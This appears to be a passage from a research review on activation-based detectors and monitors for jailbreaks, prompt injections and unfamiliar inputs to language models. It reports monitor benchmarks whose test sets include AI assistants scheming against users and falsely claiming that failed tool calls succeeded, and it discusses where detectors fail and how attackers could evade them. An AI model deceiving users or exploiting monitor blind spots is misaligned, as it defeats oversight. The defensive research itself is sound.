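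Results also vary between datasets of the same kind. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the Llama probe detected 91% of one and 43% of the other. It also detected 99% of the injections that InjecAgent places in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen3.5 2B detected none. Among harmless prompts, the Llama probe flagged 17% of the Enron emails but only 0.4% of the general instructions in the Dolly dataset. The best threshold on its score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another, so a threshold chosen on old data may work poorly on new data.

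Fomin also left out whole categories of prompt, which lowered the pooled AUROC by another 2.8 points. Nearly all of the drop in attack detection was on harmful requests. The probe caught 71% of them when one dataset was left out of training and 45% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were. For jailbreaks and injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point. The probe evidently detects AdvBench requests partly because it was trained on HarmBench, whereas the jailbreak and injection datasets have less in common with one another.

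### Do dataset shortcuts explain the drop?

The activations contain the information a probe would need to recognize which dataset a prompt came from instead of detecting the attack itself. Fomin trained a classifier to identify each prompt's source dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probe reads, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

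To find out whether attack probes rely on such information, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on any one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the full probe. If its weight stays above 1.8 whichever dataset is removed, its retention is above 0.9. If removing one dataset cuts the weight to 0.06, its retention is 0.03, even if removing any other dataset barely changes the weight. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

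A feature with low retention may still be relevant to attacks. For example, a feature that responds to requests for a password would lose most of its weight if the only large dataset of such requests were missing, even though such requests are a real attack. The password dataset accounted for six of the shortcuts on Llama, more than any other dataset that Fomin lists.

The shortcuts do not explain the drop either. When Fomin deleted all 14 from the Llama probe, its average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features probably carry the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

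Seven attempted fixes also failed to close the gap. Four of them reweighted or rebalanced the training data, and none of these helped. Training against a second network that predicts the dataset gained 0.4 points, but the results varied between runs. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma gained 0.7 points.

Removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset lowered the overall result by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. This overlap would be hard to avoid when a dataset is the only source of its kind of attack, because coming from that dataset and being that kind of attack are then almost the same property.

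### Phrasing and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what the probes learn instead of harmfulness. They trained classifiers on the activations of ordinary instructions from one dataset and harmful prompts from another, then tested the classifiers on AdvBench. The table shows the accuracy using each model's last layer.

| Model | Same datasets as in training | AdvBench |
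|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 43.4% |

The classifiers therefore labelled most of AdvBench's harmful requests harmless. Reading the first or middle layer gave similar or worse results, between 23% and 46%. Classifiers for models without safety training did about as badly, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to how chat models learn to refuse.

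Fomin's probe caught 91% of AdvBench, even though it had never seen that dataset either. The difference probably comes from the training data, since Fomin used 16 other datasets, including HarmBench, and Wang and colleagues used two. When Fomin also left HarmBench out of training, recall on AdvBench and HarmBench combined fell to 45%, close to the results in the table. More varied training data can evidently help a lot, provided some of it resembles the new attacks.

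In their main controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues used a language model to replace each dangerous word in harmful prompts with a harmless one that looks or sounds similar, such as "book" for "bomb". This removed the harm but kept the sentence structure. A probe that responds to harm should classify the new prompts as harmless. The probes on Gemma classified only about 23–30% of them correctly, whether they were support vector machines, logistic regressions or small neural networks.

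Wang and colleagues then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and accuracy recovered to 82.7% with the support vector machine and 90.2% with the neural network. The classifiers had therefore learned a way of phrasing requests that was common among the harmful training prompts. The researchers also identified trigger words as a second pattern behind the scores, and found that classifiers using only short sequences of words, with no activations, performed about as well.

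The cleaned prompts are a somewhat unnatural test because swapping words for others that sound alike can produce odd requests. These resemble neither the ordinary instructions nor the harmful prompts in the training data, but the classifier still has to assign them one of the two labels. The experiment shows that phrasing can outweigh meaning in a probe's decision, though the activations may still contain information about meaning.

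When asked whether prompts were harmful, the same three models classified between 96.5% and 100% of them correctly on two harmful and two harmless datasets, including AdvBench. Models don't recognise every kind of attack this well. When Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge prompts as safe or unsafe, it caught 86% of harmful requests but only 7% of injections hidden in emails and other documents.

Wang and colleagues withdrew one version of their paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure. They posted a revision in December and published the work in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Fomin's tests also show large losses on unseen datasets, so the paper's broad conclusion doesn't depend only on its own experiments.

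### Comparing an attack with its harmless twin

A test can be too easy even when attacks and harmless inputs come from the same source. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied AI agents that read emails, files and web pages while carrying out a task. In the usual test, a probe must separate moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 without using the language model.

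Kale and Vishwanath therefore paired each attack with a clean twin, which is the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also built look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Across six open models, the median AUROC of a standard probe fell from 0.99 in the usual test to 0.87 against the twins. The probe still scored higher than the seven numbers, which fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, so it had learned something about the injections. But at its default threshold, it flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes as attacks.

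Flaws in the training data caused much of this. When Kale and Vishwanath added twins and look-alikes to the training set as harmless examples, and also added plain-text attacks, the AUROC against new twins rose to 0.98. The probe flagged 17% of twins and 11% of look-alikes, and still caught 96% of plain-text attacks. The test tasks were new, but they came from the same four simulated applications, which included banking and travel booking.

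In applications missing from training, the new probe mainly reduced false alarms. It flagged 6% of clean twins, compared with 70% for the standard probe, but caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95%. Its AUROC for distinguishing formatted attacks from their twins was 0.92, only slightly above the standard probe's 0.90. The formatted attacks in this test still followed a template from the probe's training data.

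### Harmless text can set off the alarm

A detector can also mistake an unfamiliar topic for an attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained two linear probes on Vicuna 7B, an older open chat model, to recognise harmful requests. They tested how well each probe separated two collections of harmless text. Because neither collection was harmful, a probe that detected only harm should score about 0.5.

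| Test | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Plain harmful requests flagged | 21% | 89% |
| Harmless requests from the same benchmark flagged | 7% | 26% |

The early-layer probe was better at telling the harmless collections apart than at its intended task. The middle-layer probe did respond mainly to harm, but its threshold transferred badly. Alotaibi and Ahmed set both thresholds to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the middle-layer probe then flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. Those requests are a demanding test because the benchmark's makers wrote them as counterparts to its harmful ones. The probe also flagged 15% of a separate set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

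The same problem appears with messages from real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. They first set thresholds to flag 5% of the tidy, purpose-written instructions in Dolly. On Llama 2 7B, a linear probe with this threshold caught 95% of jailbreaks but also flagged 20% of harmless messages from real chatbot traffic. After they reset the threshold on real traffic to bring false alarms back to about 5%, the probe caught 71% of jailbreaks.

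Even a 5% false-alarm rate might be too high for a busy service. The next table shows detection rates on Llama 3 8B, averaged over the twelve families, when Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the limit to 1%. MTK compares a prompt with harmless and malicious examples at successive layers, GradSafe compares gradients, and HiddenDetect looks for activations related to refusal. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted GradSafe and HiddenDetect to this model themselves, so the table is not a fair ranking of the original methods.

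| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 65% | 20% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 9% | 1% |

The linear probe's 42% was the best result for any of the four detectors on any of the four models. MTK had the highest AUROC but caught less than half as many as the probe.

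A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low false positive rate. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts misses every attack, while one that flags slightly more than 6% catches them all. Something close to this happened with MTK on Llama 2. For one family of suffix attacks, it had an AUROC of 0.942, but it caught 11% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

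MTK's detection rate also depends on its reference examples. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of the same suffix attacks at the 5% limit. Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts built like those attacks, and MTK caught all of the attacks. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts changed nothing. However, the prompts built like suffix attacks lowered the average detection rate for the other eleven attack families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral 7B, the same kind of replacement lowered that average from 47% to 10% and did not improve detection of the suffix attacks. Adding examples of a known attack can therefore weaken detection of others.

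All of these tests use published attacks, and as Alotaibi and Ahmed's results confirm, attackers who adapt to a particular detector can defeat it.

### What survives

Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe trained on plain harmful requests, with no examples from the twelve jailbreak families. Its average AUROC on those families was still between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the model, which would be very unlikely if it had learned nothing general. It had trouble at strict thresholds mostly because a small share of harmless messages scored very high.

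Activations can also reveal attacks that text classifiers miss. Fomin compared the Llama probe, tested on unseen datasets, with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that reads only text. When both flagged 3% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 60% of injections hidden in emails and other documents, and Llama Guard caught 27%. Llama Guard did better on direct harmful requests, which its developers trained it to recognise, catching 97% while the probe caught 64%.

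Some of the loss on new datasets may come from how probes read the model's activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's message with a short instruction to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activations at the end of this instruction, then removed it before the model answered. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, the average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the average was already high. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

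Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called "A" and "B" produced about the same gain as naming the danger, while an instruction to read the message carefully had little effect on Llama. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. Still, the result fits the finding that models, when asked, can correctly judge many prompts that a probe on the unprompted activations gets wrong.

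Detectors lose less accuracy when the attacks change less. FrameShield, the jailbreak detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), lost little accuracy on most models when its calibration data didn't include the attackers' goals. A new goal is probably a milder test than a new dataset, which can change the format, the language and the type of attack at once.

### How much of the gap remains?

The answer depends on which test of ordinary shift is used for comparison. In cross-validation, Fomin's Llama probe scored 0.996, 0.13 above AP-OOD's average of 0.867 on text from outside the Pile. On unseen datasets, the four models' probes scored between 0.04 below that average and 0.05 above it. Plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.678 on the text from outside the Pile, so the probes' lead over it shrinks from about 0.32 in cross-validation to between 0.15 and 0.24 on unseen datasets. On articles unlike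 the BBC's, AP-OOD averaged 0.989, higher than any of the probes scored on unseen datasets.

These comparisons still favour the probes, which have usually trained on thousands of other attacks, often of the same general kind.

A one-class detector, such as the layer-by-layer detector of Min and colleagues, never trains on attacks, so leaving attack datasets out of training cannot lower its scores. The fairer test for such a detector is whether it gives attacks higher scores than harmless prompts that are just as unusual.

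## Which is harder when one detector faces both?

Either out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs can be harder to detect, even for the same detector with the same reference data. In text classifiers, ordinary unfamiliar text stands out from the first layers onward, while adversarial text with swapped synonyms looks normal until the last few layers. In a monitor for chat models, adding a distance score caught many more jailbreaks but almost no faked tool results, and it flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. Few studies test both kinds of input on one detector, but those that do avoid many of the differences that make scores from separate studies hard to compare.

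### One distance for two problems

The idea of using one score for both problems comes from work on images. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed Mahalanobis distances at several layers of image classifiers, using a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix. They trained two types of network on each of three image collections, then tested the score on unfamiliar images and on four attacks that alter pixels to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

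The unfamiliar images were easy to detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.972 for every combination of network, reference and unfamiliar collection. Results for the attacks varied more. The AUROC was always above 0.99 for FGSM, which shifts every pixel in a single step. For DeepFool and CW, which search for a small change just large enough to alter the answer, it ranged from 0.776 to 0.970, so even the highest was slightly below the lowest AUROC for unfamiliar images.

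Lee and colleagues used labelled examples of each anomaly to set each layer's weight, so these detectors were partly supervised. When they set the weights using only FGSM attacks, unfamiliar images sometimes became harder to detect than adversarial ones. For one network trained on 100 kinds of object, the AUROC for unfamiliar images fell from about 0.98 to between 0.82 and 0.88, while the AUROC for CW attacks fell only from 0.92 to 0.91.

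### Swapped synonyms look normal until the last layers

Chiang and Lee made a similar comparison for text, using 12-layer classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa. The reference data were long film reviews, short film reviews or news articles. For each reference, the unfamiliar texts came from the other two collections and from restaurant reviews. The attacked texts came from four synonym-substitution programs. Chiang and Lee fitted Mahalanobis scores of the same kind at every layer, using 4,000 reference texts per class and no anomalies.

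Unfamiliar text was already detectable at the first layer. Layer 2 gave the best results overall, and the lowest AUROC there was about 0.85. In deeper layers, some unfamiliar texts became harder to distinguish from the reference. When the reference was long film reviews, this happened with short film reviews and restaurant reviews, while news articles stayed distinct in every layer. This makes sense for a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, because its final layers don't need to retain the review's length or subject.

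Attacked text showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its scores in the early layers were almost the same as those of normal text, and the AUROC rose abruptly at about layer 10. The last layer was usually the best, but its AUROC could still be as low as 0.8 for the programs TextFooler and PWWS, and 0.7 for BAE. An operator who reads only one layer therefore has to compromise, because layer 2 misses the attacks and the last layer, which catches more of them, can miss some unfamiliar text.

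Attacks were easier to detect from the classifier's output than from its activations. The classifier usually gave its chosen class a probability near 1 on normal text, but often a much lower one on attacked text. The table shows the range of AUROCs for BERT, using the layer-2 score to detect unfamiliar text and output confidence to detect attacked text. The layer-2 test counted attacked texts as normal because it was meant to separate the two kinds of anomaly.

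| Reference data | Unfamiliar text, layer-2 score | Attacked text, output confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long film reviews | 0.96–1.00 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Short film reviews | 0.97–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |
| News articles | 0.86–0.93 | 0.88–0.97 |

With news as the reference, attacks were at least as easy to detect as unfamiliar text. Which kind of input is harder to detect therefore depends partly on the signal the detector uses.

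The low confidence may arise because the attack programs stop swapping words as soon as the answer changes, which tends to leave the text close to the boundary between two answers. Chiang and Lee point out that an attack only has to make the classifier wrong, and the classifier can be wrong with high confidence. An attacker who kept swapping words until the classifier gave a wrong answer with high confidence might evade this detector.

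Chiang and Lee also combined the two scores to sort texts into normal, unfamiliar and attacked. Using only normal text, they set each threshold to flag 5% of it. With 500 texts of each kind, accuracy with BERT ranged from 53% to 91%, compared with 33% for guessing. The lowest figures came from news articles attacked with BAE.

### Why small edits stay hidden and jailbreaks often do not

A synonym attack leaves most of a text's words unchanged. Suppose each swapped word moves its token's vector by 1 along some direction in an early layer, and the average token vector of a normal review varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.25. Swapping 10% of the words moves a review's average by 0.1, or 0.4 standard deviations. If every token in a text from another source is 1 away from the normal mean in that direction, the text's average is four standard deviations away.

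In later layers, the number of changed words matters less than their effect on the answer, and the attack program chooses words for that effect. Suppose the last layer places positive reviews around 3 and negative reviews around −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attack that moves a positive review to −0.3 changes the answer and leaves the review 2.7 standard deviations from the center of the nearest class. Few normal reviews lie that far out. If the attack moved the review all the way to −3, it would look like a typical negative review.

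Someone writing a jailbreak has far more freedom, because the request only has to be in a form the model can read. One jailbreak in a recent benchmark encodes its request with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and asks the model to answer in plain text. Almost none of the encoded words would appear in an ordinary conversation.

Such prompts should therefore stand out early, as unfamiliar text does, and DAN prompts and optimised suffixes did in tests by Min and colleagues. A short injection in good English within a long document is closer to a synonym attack, because most of the text remains ordinary.

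### A monitor tested on failures it has not seen

The benchmark with the ROT13 request, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), tests a monitor that reads whole conversations, including the assistant's response. Developers train their safety classifiers on such large collections of failures that researchers can't easily find one that wasn't in the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of failure for the test.

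Such a classifier is called a guard model. To add an out-of-distribution detector, the researchers took the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each conversation. They fitted a single Gaussian to the activations of safe training conversations and computed the Mahalanobis distance of each new conversation. The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ S_distance.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the choice did not depend on any of the seven test failures. The threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

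The table shows recall for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B. Instead of distance, the last column uses perplexity computed by a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. In the first four sets, the prompts are already unlike the training data. In the other three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the responses are unfamiliar.

| Failure | Unfamiliar part | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With perplexity |
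|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | Prompt | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Hidden tool use | Prompt | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Insecure code | Prompt | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Scheming | Response only | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| Extreme flattery | Response only | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Controlling advice | Response only | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

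Only the jailbreaks are attacks by a user. In the other sets, the assistant misbehaves, for example by planning in its written reasoning to harm the user without being noticed. Distance increased recall most for jailbreaks, by 18 percentage points. Jailbreak recall rose by 9 to 22 points on all six models that Feng and colleagues tested. Recall on the two tool-use sets and insecure code never exceeded 9%.

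Distance raised average recall across the seven unfamiliar failures from 31% to 38%. The paper's own averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, are higher because they also include unsafe conversations that resemble the training data.

Distance added more for scheming, where only the response is new, than for the two tool-use sets or insecure code. Whether the unfamiliar part is in the prompt or the response therefore does not predict how much distance helps. But its location matters for a detector that reads only the user's input. The prompts for scheming, flattery and controlling advice resemble those in the training data, so such a detector would have almost nothing to detect.

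### Why the tool failures are hard to catch

In one example of deception about tools, a user asks for a playlist called "Gym Beats". The tool returns an error, but the assistant says it has created the playlist. Each message would be normal in another conversation. The failure is the mismatch between the error and the assistant's next sentence, so, like a synonym attack, it changes only a small part of the text.

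Feng and colleagues observed this directly with perplexity. Flattering responses contained many unexpected tokens, which raised the average for the whole conversation, but the deceptive tool conversations contained too few to show up in the average.

The way the monitor combines its scores may cause further misses. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation at a distance of 90 gets 9 points from the distance, enough to flag it alone. But if the guard model gives it a confidently safe score of −6, the total is 3, which is below the threshold. The published results always combine distance with the guard model's score, so low recall doesn't necessarily mean that the activations looked normal.

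These sets also lack harmless counterparts, so even if distance had flagged every insecure-code conversation, it might just have been detecting code. Feng and colleagues did check that the conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading difficulty, which makes those two factors less likely explanations.

### Nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations

MOOD includes one set of unfamiliar but harmless inputs, 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4% of them, compared with 64.7% of jailbreaks. In this comparison, the shift to Swahili was much easier to detect than the attacks, but each detection was a false alarm. A bank using this monitor with only English reference data would probably flag a customer who asks in Swahili how to block a lost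 card.

Perplexity, combined with the same guard model, reversed the order, flagging 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and 61.1% of the jailbreaks. Gemma's pretraining data probably included enough Swahili for it to predict simple sentences fairly well, even though their activations in the guard model were far from the English reference.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance. The share flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the harmful sets stayed at 44.8%.

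So few examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, which can be very small in some directions. Suppose 10,000 English reference vectors have a variance of 0.0001 along one direction, and Swahili vectors lie 1 away from the English mean along it. That direction adds 1/0.0001 = 10,000 to the squared distance of a Swahili conversation. Adding 20 Swahili vectors to the reference set increases its size by only 0.2% but raises the variance about twentyfold, to about 0.0021, so the same direction now adds only about 480.

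This makes false alarms easy to correct once an operator has noticed them and checked that the conversations are harmless. But the correction applies to everything in that direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. None of the seven harmful sets is in Swahili, so we can't tell from the unchanged recall whether the monitor got worse at catching them.

### Do activations merge what training ignored?

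To understand where distance helps, Feng and colleagues plotted activations from the guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B along their main directions of variation. Conversations like those in the training data lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattery and controlling advice fell along the same line, although the training data excluded both. The tool failures and insecure code lay farther from that line.

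Their explanation is that a model's representations can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training. A guard model only has to classify a response as safe or unsafe. Suppose the pretrained model represents both how harmful a response is and how flattering it is. If only harm affects the guard model's training, the activations at its last token may eventually carry little information about flattery. A strangely flattering response would then have much the same activations as any other response that seemed equally harmful, so a distance computed from those activations could not be used to detect the new style.

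The plot is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Feng and colleagues observe that Mahalanobis distance improved recall most for the sets farthest from the line, but they measure improvement relative to the guard model's recall. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. In percentage points, the tool failures and insecure code gained the least. The plot also shows the directions with the most variance, whereas Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to those with the least. Two sets can therefore be far apart on the plot without being far apart in Mahalanobis distance.

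Another of their experiments fits the explanation better. When they added the hidden-tool-use conversations to the training data for Gemma 2 9B, the guard model's recall on lying about missing or failed tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. The activations may have begun to separate honest from dishonest tool use once the training labels depended on that difference. But the two sets of conversations are also similar, and the experiment measured the guard model's own judgments, not a distance score.

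Distances computed from the last token of pretrained Gemma 2 9B, before safety training had merged anything, gave lower recall on all seven failures than distances from the last token of the guard model, including 1.8% instead of 8.5% on hidden tool use. This suggests that merging is not the main reason for missed failures. The pretrained activations may vary in so many ways unrelated to safety that the relevant differences add little to the distance. If so, merging could hide some unfamiliar responses while making others easier to find, much as fine-tuning BERT on an assistant's normal requests made unfamiliar requests easier to detect.

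### Does a change in behaviour give attacks away?

Adversarial inputs might be easier to detect because of how attackers select them. Attackers normally keep an input only if it changes the model's output, and any input that does so must also change some activations. An out-of-distribution input, such as a news article from a different publisher, has not been selected this way, and the model may process it just as it processes familiar news.

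The results for synonym attacks partly fit this hypothesis. Chiang and Lee used only attacks that had fooled the classifier, and these became visible in the layers closest to the answer. But they were harder to detect than most unfamiliar text. An attack can also change a model's behaviour without producing unusual activations, since the activations can move from one normal region to another. Some of the detectors that Gupta and Tembey tested on prompt injections gave higher scores to failed attacks than to successful ones.

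Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a more direct test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, changing how models behave while keeping the text almost the same. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on several question-answering tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned a name from another, such as Bob. In one task, the models had to answer whether the named person thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants.

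The researchers trained most of their detectors only on easy questions with names from the Alice group. They tested the detectors on hard questions with names from both groups, and none of these names had appeared in the training data. They also measured how much changing the name altered each model's answers. Detection was generally better for models whose answers changed more, but there were clear exceptions. The table shows some of the results, with AUROC averaged over the detectors they tried.

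| Task | Model | Did the name change the answers? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Addition | Llama | Yes | 0.932 |
| Hemisphere of a city | Mistral | Yes | 0.804 |
| Hemisphere of a city | Llama | Barely | 0.524 |
| City population | Mistral | Yes | 0.909 |
| City population | Llama | Yes | 0.494 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Llama | Yes | 0.528 |
| Modular addition | Mistral | Barely | 0.878 |

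The first three rows fit the hypothesis. But on sentiment and population, the detectors were close to chance even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups. On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its answers, but the detectors still did well. The detectors may have picked up which group a name belonged to, since fine-tuning had taught the models to distinguish the groups. In an earlier version of the test with only one name per group, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did better on most tasks.

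The distance between the two groups' activations predicted detector performance better than the change in answers did. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the groups' average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A large change in answers seems to help detection only if the activations are also far enough apart.

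Detection seems to depend little on whether the model's answer changes. The unreliable rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so on some questions both groups of names should lead to the same output. If a changed answer made an input easier to detect, AUROC should be lower on these questions. It was higher, though often only slightly, in 16 of 18 combinations of model and detector, counting only detectors fitted without test data. For the Mahalanobis detector on Llama, it was 0.750 when the answers agreed and 0.712 when they differed. The detectors may be responding to the procedure the model follows, or just to the name.

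An exploratory test on adversarial images gives the hypothesis some further support. The research group EleutherAI used Mahalanobis distance to detect these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in a classifier built to resist attacks. Small changes to an image may have less effect inside a resistant classifier, which could leave less for a detector to find.

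The name experiments also contain an ordinary shift, because the detectors were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population task at layer 16, the direction with the most variance separated the two groups of names. The direction with the second-most variance separated easy questions from hard ones, even when both had names from the Alice group. A distance score adds the deviations along both directions. It can rank every hard question with the unreliable rule above every normal hard question, which gives an AUROC of 1. A threshold set on easy questions can still flag all the hard questions, including the normal ones.

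## Why is a known kind of attack easier to detect than anything unfamiliar?

A detector built for one kind of attack can measure the change that attack makes to the activations. A detector of anything unfamiliar has to respond to changes in every direction, so ordinary variation in other directions can hide the change it needs to detect. In a simple model with 4,096 dimensions, a probe trained on labelled examples detects a shift with an AUROC of 0.98, while a distance score detects the same shift with an AUROC of only 0.53. Some gap between the two kinds of detector would therefore appear even if attacks and unfamiliar texts changed the activations by the same amount.

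### The best test needs two distributions

Let p(v) be the probability density of the activations v on normal inputs, and q(v) their density on one kind of attack. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best possible test. Among all tests with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest recall flags the inputs with the largest likelihood ratio

L(v) = q(v) / p(v).

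An operator can tolerate only so many false alarms, so a useful flag has to catch a much larger share of attacks than of normal traffic. Suppose role-play openings make up 40% of the attacks on a bank's assistant and 1% of its normal traffic, while messages in Swahili make up 0.1% of both. Flagging role-play openings catches 40% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Flagging Swahili messages catches 0.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than flagging messages at random.

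A one-class detector has no q, so it ranks inputs by how small p is. It would flag the Swahili messages first, because they are ten times rarer than role-play in normal traffic. Ranking by 1/p gives the same order as the likelihood ratio with a constant q, so it in effect assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over all possible activations. That assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, since points spread evenly by length are not spread evenly by squared length. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that changing coordinates changes p but not the likelihood ratio.

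With a large language model, p itself is uncertain. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) note in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that it is impractical to compute the average activation over a whole training corpus, and that a small sample of such varied text can easily be biased.

### No score is best against every alternative

Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 along one coordinate v, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. The best score is v, with an AUROC of 0.921. If the unfamiliar inputs have mean −2 instead, the same score has an AUROC of 0.079, and the best score is −v. Squared distance from the normal mean, v², works in both cases, but its AUROC is only 0.855.

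Li and colleagues use the case with mean 2 to show that a worse description of the normal data can make a better detector. They model the normal data as a bell curve with mean μ and score each input by how improbable it is under that curve. With μ = 0, the curve describes the data perfectly and the AUROC is 0.855. Moving μ towards minus infinity makes the curve describe the data far worse, but it raises the AUROC towards 0.921, because the score then ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie. Someone who has only the normal data has no reason to move μ left rather than right.

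Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For any score, one can construct a case where it does worse than chance. If a new source sends only messages like the half of normal traffic that the detector scores as least suspicious, the detector's AUROC on that source is 0.25, where chance is 0.5. This could plausibly happen if a bank takes over a rival and thousands of new customers all ask the same routine question.

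### What can a detector learn from normal examples alone?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether any learning procedure can detect unfamiliar inputs without having seen examples of them. They consider a fixed set of classifiers and a family of possible pairs of distributions, one normal and one unfamiliar. They call detection learnable if, as the number of normal examples grows, some procedure's expected error approaches the lowest error that any of these classifiers can reach. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair, whatever share of the inputs is unfamiliar.

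Their first impossibility result concerns overlap, where some inputs can come from either distribution. If even one pair in the family overlaps, detection is not learnable, provided that the classifiers can get the error down to zero on normal inputs and on unfamiliar inputs. Different classifiers can do each, so a set that includes "flag nothing" and "flag everything" qualifies. Suppose requests for a balance are equally common in both distributions. The best classifier accepts these requests if unfamiliar traffic is rare and flags them if it is the majority. The normal examples are identical in both situations, so any procedure that learns from them must make the same choice each time.

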